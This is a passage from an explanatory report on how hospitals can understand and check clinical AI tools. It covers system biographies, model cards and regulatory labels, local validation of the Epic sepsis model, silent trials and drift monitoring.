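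Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed, three with SMILY and three with a plain list of similar images. On seven-point scales, they rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7 against 3.7) and the system as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, but a study this small would have detected only a large difference. Both versions searched for similar images, so the study did not test whether searching is better than not searching.

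The pathologists also used the controls to investigate the algorithm. When the results surprised them, they didn't know whether the search had gone wrong or had picked up something they had missed. Some cropped out the feature they suspected of misleading the algorithm and searched again.

SMILY's library held past patients' images and diagnoses but no record of what an AI system had predicted for them, so it could help a pathologist assess a patient but not an AI's classification. Procter and colleagues proposed applying the same search to cases that an AI system had already classified.

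### Social transparency

The idea of showing colleagues' decisions next to the AI's output has a separate origin in *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021), which calls it social transparency. In the paper's workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies settled on four things they wanted to know about earlier users, the "4W": who did what with the AI's output, when, and why.

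The researchers then interviewed 29 people about a mock-up of a sales tool. The AI recommended a price of $100 for a software contract and gave a technical explanation. Participants named their own price, saw how three colleagues had handled earlier recommendations, and named a price again. The average price fell from about $111 to $74, and participants' average confidence in their decisions rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Some said they trusted the AI less and themselves more after seeing their colleagues' decisions.

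Nobody can say whether the new prices were better, because the researchers invented the sale and had no comparison group. One of the three colleagues was a director who had sold below cost, and some participants took this as permission to do the same. Junior doctors might likewise take a senior consultant's note as permission to do what the consultant did, whether or not the consultant was right. Showing the outcome next to the note would partly guard against this.

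Procter and colleagues object that none of the participants was a healthcare professional, although one was a medically qualified data scientist who worked in oncology. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) notes that the approach works whether or not anybody can see inside the AI. A hospital could therefore use it with a commercial product whose workings are secret.

### Biographies that clinicians form for themselves

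Clinicians start to form a view of a system's record within a few cases. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists tried a prototype on four invented patients. It predicted whether treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia suited each patient, and showed the certainty of each prediction and which of the patient's answers counted for and against it.

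The psychologists compared each prediction with their own judgement, and they trusted the software more as they saw its predictions agree with them. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then acknowledged that both might be wrong. Once they had built this trust, a disagreement made them look again but didn't destroy it. In one case, a patient's questionnaire totals were all low, and several psychologists didn't notice that he had reported a phobia until the software's explanation listed that answer.

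This biography includes no outcomes. Agreement between the clinician and the software is weak evidence if both make the same mistakes, which was a real possibility here because the developers had trained the model on the clinic's past decisions. In an earlier test on patients outside the training data, the model had matched the clinic's choice 79% of the time, averaged across the four treatments. The interviewers did not show the psychologists any such figures, and the psychologists said they would want evidence of the model's validity before using it.

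*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes clinicians who compared their own assessment of each infant with the output of a system that predicts cerebral palsy. They mostly agreed with it until it gave an infant they considered low-risk a 76% chance of the condition. Only the child's later development could show who was right, and by then a clinician who relied on memory might have forgotten the disagreement.

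Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The staff looked at a mock-up that rated three hypothetical patients' risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus. No model was running, so the interviews show only how staff expected to come to trust such a tool. One wanted to use it alongside normal practice to see whether it helped. Another would ask for an explanation only if the AI's rating differed from their own.

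Some of their complaints also apply to a written biography. The mock-up numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, which left staff unsure how to read the graph. One clinician asked when a patient's drug use had been recorded, since staff don't update such details at every visit.

### What nobody has built yet

No published study appears to have built a complete system biography and evaluated it in patient care. Procter and colleagues left the concept's design and evaluation to later work. Researchers have since built and tested pieces of it, including the Danish prototype's explanations and the search for similar skin images in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Neither combined a hospital's past outputs with its staff's reasons and its patients' outcomes. The practical problems are therefore only predicted, and nobody knows how serious they would be.

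The most basic problem is that some outcomes are unknown. A woman who is recalled may have a biopsy within weeks, but if she is cleared, nobody may know whether that was right until her next screening. A success rate based only on known outcomes therefore mostly describes patients who were investigated. Suppose the radiologist's search had found 60 similar films, 20 of them still without an outcome, and the software was right about 34 of the other 40. Its success rate on all 60 could be anywhere from 57% to 90%, even before allowing for chance. The biography should show those 20 cases as unknown, and the hospital could reduce their number by following up a random sample of patients who were not investigated.

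Even a known outcome can mislead. If an alert prompts a nurse to treat a patient who then doesn't deteriorate, the entry will look like a false alarm. In the Danish clinic, the "correct" answer was the treatment a psychologist had chosen, so a biography that used it would measure agreement with the clinic, not whether patients got better. Procter and colleagues say only that the true diagnosis would be added as it became available, which doesn't solve either problem.

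Updates break the record's continuity. Suppose 25 of the 40 similar films were read by an older version of the software, and the current version was right about 13 of the other 15. The success rate hardly changes, at 87%, but the interval widens to 62–96%. The hospital could recover the larger sample by running the new version on the stored images, provided the developer had not used them for training. Colleagues' old notes would be harder to reuse, because they are about marks that the new version might not make.

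Users who decide what counts as similar can also keep searching until they like the answer. A radiologist inclined to trust the software might find 34 correct out of 40, add filters for age, breast density and X-ray machine, and finish with four out of four, which is a higher percentage but much weaker evidence. Cai and colleagues recognise this danger, and one of their pathologists worried about putting too much personal interpretation into the sliders. They suggest, but did not test, having the software point out searches the user hasn't tried or alert her when a new search strengthens a diagnosis she wasn't considering. A simpler precaution would be for the department to agree a standard search for each type of case and show its result next to the user's own. The department would need a definition of similar cases anyway to check that the software behaves predictably on them, as *From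 Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) requires.

A search can't match patients on information that nobody recorded. The HIV clinicians considered unstable housing one of the main reasons treatment fails, but many medical databases don't include it. Two patients with the same viral load would look alike to the software, while a social worker who knew that one of them was homeless would expect very different results for each.

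Staff may write less candidly if their notes can be used against them. One of Ehsan and colleagues' participants, a security analyst, thought that such notes would be extremely useful in audits but saw a "dark side" in organisations that like to watch their employees. Clinicians might protect themselves with phrases such as "followed protocol", from which colleagues learn nothing. The participants ranked what a colleague had done, and why, well above who it was, so it might help if a biography showed only the writer's role and reserved the name for formal investigations. In a small department, though, colleagues would often guess who had written a note.

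Finally, the notes take time to write. At one minute each, notes on the 61,248 readings in the AI group of the Swedish trial would have taken about 1,000 hours. AI support saved roughly 48,000 readings in that trial, so if a reading also took a minute, the notes would have taken more time than the AI saved. Software could fill in the outputs and versions automatically and ask for a reason only when the user disagreed with the AI. That would greatly reduce the work, but no reasons would be recorded when the clinician and the AI made the same mistake.

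## Documentation written by developers

Until a hospital installs an AI system, most of what it knows about the system comes from developer documentation, which describes the system's purpose, training data, performance and limits. The system biography, a record of the system in use, is still empty on the day of installation. Some of the information in developer documentation would never appear in that record, however long the hospital kept it.

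One example is intended use. BriefCase-Triage, from the imaging AI company Aidoc, flags head scans with signs of bleeding so that radiologists can read them sooner. Its log would look much the same whether a hospital used the flags only to reorder the queue or its tired doctors had begun to treat unflagged scans as clear. Someone would have to know what Aidoc designed the tool for to recognize the second use as misuse. The mammography readers who were reassured by missing prompts made a similar mistake.

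A hospital can't tell from a system's outputs which patients' data the developers trained it on, or what it will do when information is missing. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) gives the example of a system that reads both vital signs and clinical notes. Its developers should decide in advance what it does when there are no notes, for instance that it falls back on vital signs alone. A hospital that isn't told this would have to find out by using the system on its own patients.

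Documentation can also give test results for more patients than a hospital will see in its first months of using a tool, broken down by age, sex or equipment. Suppose a maker tested a tool on 400 patients with a disease and it detected the disease in 360, a sensitivity of 90%. If 40 of the 400 were over 80 and the tool detected the disease in only 25 of them, its sensitivity was 63% for that group and 93% for the younger patients. The 63% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 76%, but staff on a geriatric ward could learn of the problem from it before the tool missed diagnoses there.

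The mix of patients in the test also matters, because the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the disease is. If a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and half the test patients had the disease, 90% of its alerts in the test were correct. In an emergency department where 5% of patients have the disease, the same tool would produce 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 32% would be correct. A data team can do this calculation before the hospital buys the tool if the maker reports its sensitivity and specificity.

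### From model cards to nutrition labels

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed documenting AI models with model cards. The software group mlr-org provides a template based on their headings, which include the model's intended uses and users, the uses outside its scope, and the groups and conditions that might affect its performance. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets, the datasheet, in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where components come with datasheets. A dataset's datasheet covers why the data was collected, who is in it, how it was labelled and who will maintain it.

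Both forms were designed for machine learning in general. For healthcare, Bakumenko and colleagues would add the patients and care settings the model is intended for, its known limits, and the demographics and other illnesses of the patients in the development data.

The "Model Facts" label followed in March 2020. In *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the label's makers at a Duke University innovation centre call it the first AI product label in healthcare. They wrote it for the clinicians who would use the AI tool, not for engineers.

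The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, has since developed the applied model card. The card covers the developer's identity, intended uses, target patients, performance, security accreditations, risks and ethical considerations. Contributors to the first draft (CHAI, 2024) came from Duke, Microsoft, Oracle and other organisations. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, compared the card to a nutrition label and described it as a tool for health systems deciding what to buy (Becker's Hospital Review, *The organization rolling out AI 'nutrition labels' for healthcare*).

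Aidoc completed the first card, for BriefCase-Triage, in 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. CHAI now uses Aidoc's card as the example for other companies in its public registry, according to its *Applied Model Card* web page. In slides about the registry, CHAI asks vendors to share as much as they can without compromising their intellectual property. CHAI probably needs this exception to get companies to take part, but it lets them withhold details of the training data that a hospital might want.

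HL7 International's draft technical standard, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, includes an example in which software attaches Aidoc's card to electronic health data. If hospitals adopted the standard, a doctor who received a result from elsewhere could look up the software that produced it.

### The Sepsis Watch label, field by field

The first Model Facts label is a useful example because it is short and describes a system in use, Sepsis Watch. The system estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for emergency department patients at Duke University Hospital.

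| Field | Content of the label |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, last updated in January 2020 |
| Output | The probability, from 0 to 100%, that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours, recalculated every hour |
| Target population | Adults in the hospital's emergency department |
| Inputs | Demographics, vital signs, laboratory results and medication given |
| Training data | Patients at the same hospital, October 2014 to December 2015 |
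| Test results | Figures for past Duke patients, with prospective and external results still to come |
| Directions | A nurse from the rapid response team reviews each high-risk patient with an emergency doctor |
| Warnings | No testing in intensive care, no reasons given for scores, no use in other hospitals without further evaluation |
| When to stop | If staff raise concerns about its usefulness, or if the data change so much that the model needs retraining |

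A doctor in the emergency department could learn from the label that a low score at noon does not predict a patient's condition that evening, and that she should ignore the score once the patient moves to intensive care. She would need to read the label only once, perhaps during training. It would not help her decide whether a particular high score was a false alarm.

A data team at another hospital could do more with the label. The team could check whether its own records contain the listed inputs, and see from the training field that every patient came from one American hospital several years earlier. If both hospitals defined sepsis in the same way, it could also run the model on its own past patients and compare the results with Duke's. The label's instructions call for such a test before the model is used.

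An auditor could check practice against the directions, for example by counting how many high-risk patients a nurse had reviewed with a doctor, or by finding out whether the installed version was still 1.0 and whether anyone had filled in the missing test results. The field on when to stop using the model would have been especially useful, because the label came out just as Covid-19 was bringing a new kind of patient into American hospitals. Staff could learn from this field which kind of change to worry about, but they would have needed current data to know whether the change had affected the model.

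### A federal rule and its withdrawal

Duke produced the second version of its label in response to a US rule known as HTI-1, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) announced. The rule came from an HHS office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC certifies patient-record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. HTI-1 set out documentation requirements for predictive tools in this software, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores.

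From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The list in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) starts with the developer's contact details, the source of funding and the type of output. It also includes the intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, and plans for monitoring and updates. Oracle's record system keeps these attributes in a library where users can also update details and submit feedback, according to Oracle's guide to the *DSI Reference Library*.

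Record vendors did not have to fill in the attributes for tools that their customers had built or bought from other companies, even if the results appeared inside the vendor's software (ONC, 2024). A hospital that added an outside company's sepsis model could therefore find the attribute fields empty.

ONC proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 and confirmed the removal on 26 October 2026 in its HTI-5 rule. The requirement remains in force until 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule also ends developers' federal duty to manage the risks of these tools, which included monitoring for drift, according to Pennic's (2026) *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion in that title is HHS's estimate of savings from the whole rule, which also removes many requirements unrelated to AI.

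In the proposal, ONC (2025) gave several reasons for the change.

- Record vendors had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients.
- ONC knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened, recorded or changed one.
- It had predicted that better-informed choices of sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but had found no research showing such benefits.
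- The vendors objected that they carried duties that other companies with similar AI products did not.

The point about clinicians is convincing and fits the Sepsis Watch example. But ONC also concluded that it had been wrong to expect the attributes to help organisations choose tools. The vendors' reports do not support that conclusion, because they were about clinicians during care. The rest of ONC's case relies on a lack of published evidence after less than a year, and hospitals seldom publish which documents a purchasing committee has read. The complaint about unequal treatment could equally justify extending the duty to the other companies, although ONC notes that its legal powers are limited.

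Most of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that the documentation's real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

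### Device labels and technical files

Many predictive tools in patient records fall outside medical device regulation, but imaging AI usually counts as a device. In the United States, device makers must provide labelling with directions for use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that makers tell users that the device contains AI, what its inputs and outputs are, how well it performs and what its known limits are. It offers a model card as one possible format. Because these are draft recommendations, makers can choose another approach.

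The FDA also lets makers obtain advance authorisation for specified changes to an AI device, such as retraining it on images from new scanners. It expects makers to tell users about these planned changes, which matters to hospitals because the software may change after they have tested it.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires a technical file and instructions for use. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. The Act's technical file describes the system's design, the origin of its training data, its tests, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan for monitoring it on the market. A maker can combine the files for the two laws. As of December 2026, the AI Act's additional duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

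The technical file goes to assessors and regulators, while hospitals get the instructions for use. These must cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, planned changes, maintenance and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. A hospital can use the instructions to run its own tests, but has to trust that the assessor has examined the rest.

### What outsiders can read

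The FDA publishes a short summary for most of the devices it clears, and three studies from 2025 checked what these summaries contain. Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The summaries omitted the study design for 46.7% of the devices, the training sample size for 53.3%, and demographic information for 95.5%.

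Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and found a clinical performance study for 505 (55.9%). Of those 505, only 28.7% had results by sex and 23.2% by age. A hospital that wanted to know how a device performed on women over 80 would usually have to ask the maker.

The third study, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, scored 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the accuracy figures. The average score was 3.3. It rose by only about 0.9 points after the FDA and its partners published principles for machine learning in 2021.

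The three studies drew on the same public list of devices, so they overlap heavily and are not independent confirmations. They also covered only public information. Makers may have given more to the FDA, and may give more to a hospital that asks or signs a confidentiality agreement. Another reason for the gaps is that most of these devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which often does not require a new clinical study.

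Products approved for sale in Europe are documented no better. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 such radiology products against a detailed questionnaire. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The researchers found large gaps in the information about training data and about the limits on where hospitals should use the products. The sample is small, and a low score might reflect a website with little detail rather than a poor product.

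### Does documentation create trust?

Companies hope that documentation builds trust. An Aidoc executive quoted by CHAI said that the applied model card lets vendors "build trust with providers". But hospital staff may never read the card, and if they do, it can mislead them.

A developer's model card may be out of date if the software has been updated. The newer version of the Transpara screening software gave its top score to more of the screen-detected cancers than the older version did. After such an update, the old card would still describe the older version accurately and completely, but the hospital would no longer have that version.

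Developers may also write documentation partly to protect themselves. The Sepsis Watch label states that the model is not meant to guide or drive clinical care. Yet under its directions, a nurse raises every high-risk patient with a doctor, who then decides about treatment, and this is guiding care in the ordinary sense. The disclaimer may be a reasonable reminder for doctors to use their own judgement. It could also help the developer in a lawsuit, and doctors can't learn from it how much weight to give a score.

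Documents can also leave out what matters most. Nonalgorithmic argues that labels help to reveal whose interests a tool serves, and cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to authorise treatment and earn part of their fee from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised this to 84%, so the reviewers reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI did not approve. These numbers came from government records of the system in use, which a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. A source attribute naming who funded the tool's development would not have revealed them.

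A completed model card is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because the vendor of a poor system can fill one in too. Specific claims in the card are more valuable, because a hospital can test them and hold the vendor to them, which it cannot do with a description like "highly accurate". If a vendor states a sensitivity of 90% for patients over 80 and the hospital measures 70%, the hospital has grounds to demand a correction or leave the contract.

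The best argument for documentation that clinicians never open is that other people read it and clinicians benefit from their work. Few doctors reread a drug's full prescribing information before each prescription, but pharmacists and the committees that choose a hospital's medicines rely on it. Likewise, a purchasing team can reject an AI tool trained only on adults before it reaches a children's ward, and an auditor needs to know what the developer promised to judge whether the system has fallen short. The argument fails in hospitals where nobody reads the documentation. It also depends on specific figures, which public documents often omit.

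## Data for validation and audit

A hospital has to measure how the software performs on its own patients to find out whether the vendor's figures hold for them. It needs records of what the software produced and what then happened to each patient, and people who can analyse the two together.

1. Staff link the system's outputs to patients' outcomes.
2. In local validation, a data team runs the system on the hospital's own past patients and measures its performance.
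3. In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients, but clinicians do not see its outputs.
4. At go-live, clinicians start to see the outputs, often on one ward first, with a threshold chosen from the earlier results.
5. During monitoring, the team watches for changes in the patients, the outputs and the accuracy.
6. In an audit, examiners test the system and the way staff use it against stated criteria, and someone must answer their findings.

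According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, nobody systematically re-evaluates most of the clinical AI tools in use, and health systems rarely fund such work. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 49 people in five European research projects on imaging AI. Seven of the 19 clinical respondents said they never tested models on outside data, although their projects were meant to develop such models.

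### Linking outputs to outcomes

Matching outputs to outcomes is simple if a later blood test gives the answer. In pathology, experts often disagree about the same slide, so someone has to decide what counts as the right answer. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several pathologists, extra laboratory tests or, where available, the patient's later outcome. A consensus takes several experts' time, and a later outcome may take years to appear.

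Sepsis has no single confirming test. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, the definition researchers usually use, 3,881 under the one used for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under the one used for hospital quality reporting. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore seem to have a better or worse prediction tool, even if the tool itself had not changed.

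Hospitals also store the same fact in different ways. For example, two hospitals may file lactate results under different codes and in different units. A shared data model solves this by giving hospitals the same table layout and standard codes, so an analyst can write a query once and each hospital can run it on its own records. The best-known is the OMOP Common Data Model. *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks using it cover nearly one billion patients in 83 countries.

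Converting records takes effort, and a mistake in the conversion affects every later result. Dutta and colleagues had to match their model's inputs to local equivalents by hand, and they checked their queries and definitions against 35 randomly chosen patient records. A shared model also doesn't settle which definition of sepsis to use.

### Predictive value and calibration

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It falls when a condition is rarer, as in the earlier emergency department example, while negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition, rises. This dependence on prevalence is the simplest reason to validate a tool locally. The table shows one tool, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

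| | 10% of patients have the condition | 2% of patients have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.6% | 99.5% |

If Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and p the share of patients with the condition, then

positive predictive value = (Se × p) / [ Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) ]

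Staff using the same tool would check about two patients for each real case at the first hospital and about seven at the second. In practice, sensitivity and specificity can also change between hospitals. A tool that easily picks out one seriously ill patient in a general emergency department may perform poorly on a ward where everyone is seriously ill.

Calibration applies to risk estimates as well as confidence scores, so about 60 of 200 patients with an estimated risk of 30% should have the condition. Suppose the first hospital's estimates are well calibrated and the two hospitals differ only in how common the condition is. The odds for an average patient are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 49 at the second, which is 5.4 times lower. A 30% risk means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Dividing by 5.4 gives the same patient's odds at the second hospital, about 0.08, which is a risk of just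 over 7%. A doctor there who relied on the 30% estimate would think the patient four times as likely to be ill as she was.

Many studies lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of either of these measures. AUROC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. AUROC depends only on how the system ranks patients, so the mistaken 30% would not lower it.

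### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that calculated a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Their results, published in 2021, showed an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

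The gap between 0.63 and the vendor's figures came largely from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and the first version used antibiotics as an input. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients or hospitals. A hospital that had read only the information sheet would not have known to ask about the definition.

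*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. Part of this variation comes from how the tests were done. Dutta and colleagues explain that the lowest figure came from a study that counted only the scores from before treatment began. Part of it comes from differences between hospitals. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

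One before-and-after study reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after alerts from the first version began. Dutta and colleagues consider the study highly prone to bias. It identified patients by billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own past patients before use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had just switched to this version. For a fair comparison, the researchers used the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

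| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one at every site, where the old one had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. This time, the results were also consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But hospitals could not have used each other's alert thresholds. At MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were less reliable than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

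The 60% is also a little high because Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. They did so because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts caught about 42% of the total. Leaving them out is partly fair, since no tool can give much warning of sepsis that is present on arrival, but a manager who read "60%" might expect the alerts to cover everyone.

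Most alerts were still wrong. If staff had responded to every score above the threshold, they would have checked between 21 and 35 scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Counted per hospital stay, the figure was four to eight. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have cut the number of alerts considerably, but would not have made each one more reliable.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 on the definition it had been trained on. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, 11.4% of alerts were right, and the median warning time was 3.4 hours. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor's first lactate test, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Fewer than half of the alerts were right at any threshold. The scores also could not be read as probabilities, since a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

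The improvement seems real, though none of these studies was designed to test whether patients do better with the alerts. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Silent trials

Tests on past records miss problems that arise only with live data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The team found changes in the infants' ages, in how often the obstructed kidney was on each side, and in the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial, doctors would have received random advice about which infants might need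 surgery.

Hospitals also use silent trials to prepare for go-live. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial in which the team ran its software without showing radiologists the output, then used the results to choose settings and write the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compares predictions stored for 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital over six months with the actual lengths of stay, month by month.

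A silent trial should run until it has enough cases, rather than for a fixed time. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way, a hospital needs roughly 62 patients with the condition (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1²). If 2% of patients have it, the trial needs about 3,100 patients in total. Three months may be more than enough in a large emergency department and far too short in a small clinic.

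A silent trial raises an ethical problem because the hospital holds predictions that nobody acts on. If the software flags a tumour that the radiologist missed, the patient benefits only if someone reviews the output in time. But clinicians who receive some of the results are no longer working without the software, so the team must decide in advance which findings justify telling them.

A silent trial also cannot show what clinicians will do with the outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, for instance, that such a trial cannot directly establish whether software saves pathologists time. The mammography tool with the unexplained prompts would have passed a silent trial comfortably because it marked most cancers, but the trouble began when readers saw its marks. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials alongside off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how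 patients would have fared if clinicians had followed the AI's advice.

Reviewers agree that silent trials are poorly standardised. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* and introduce CANAIRI, an international collaboration on silent trials. A scoping review from the same circle found huge differences in how researchers run these trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. No formal guidelines exist yet, but CANAIRI is writing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

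In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, for any evidence on clinical AI after development. They screened 628 records and kept 18 studies, only a few of which followed a system in live use, mostly in radiology and in wealthy countries. The evidence for silent trials therefore consists largely of striking individual cases such as the kidney model. No comparison shows that hospitals that run silent trials end up with safer systems, although skipping one seems unlikely to help.

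### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, and it has several causes. The patients may change, as they did in the Covid-19 pandemic. A change in equipment may give a slightly different number for the same blood sample. Medical practice may change, so that an old warning sign no longer carries the same risk. The vendor may also update the software.

The studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed show why a single accuracy figure is a poor way to detect problems with a model. In one, calibration deteriorated while the ranking of patients stayed fairly stable. In another, the data shifted in ways that mattered clinically without any obvious drop in overall performance. In a third, researchers traced false alarms to scanners from particular manufacturers. Drift isn't inevitable. One model remained stable although the patients and the hospital changed, and Dutta and colleagues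 saw no drift in the sepsis model in weekly checks over less than six months.

Missed cases are the most serious errors, and they take the longest to detect. Suppose a tool's sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 75%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

n = [ 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25) ]² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 113

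If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital must follow about 11,300 patients to find 113 cases, which would take nearly a year at 1,000 patients a month. By then the tool would have missed about 28 of the 113 cases instead of 17. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the old figure of 85% exactly. If it had to estimate that figure from an earlier sample, it would need about 250 cases in each period.

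Changes in a tool's inputs and outputs show up much sooner than changes in its accuracy, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. If a tool normally flags 10% of patients and flags 15% of the next 1,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The shift doesn't prove that the tool has become less accurate, since more of that week's patients may be sick, but it is a reason for the data team to investigate. A sensible plan is to monitor inputs and outputs constantly and check accuracy at longer intervals.

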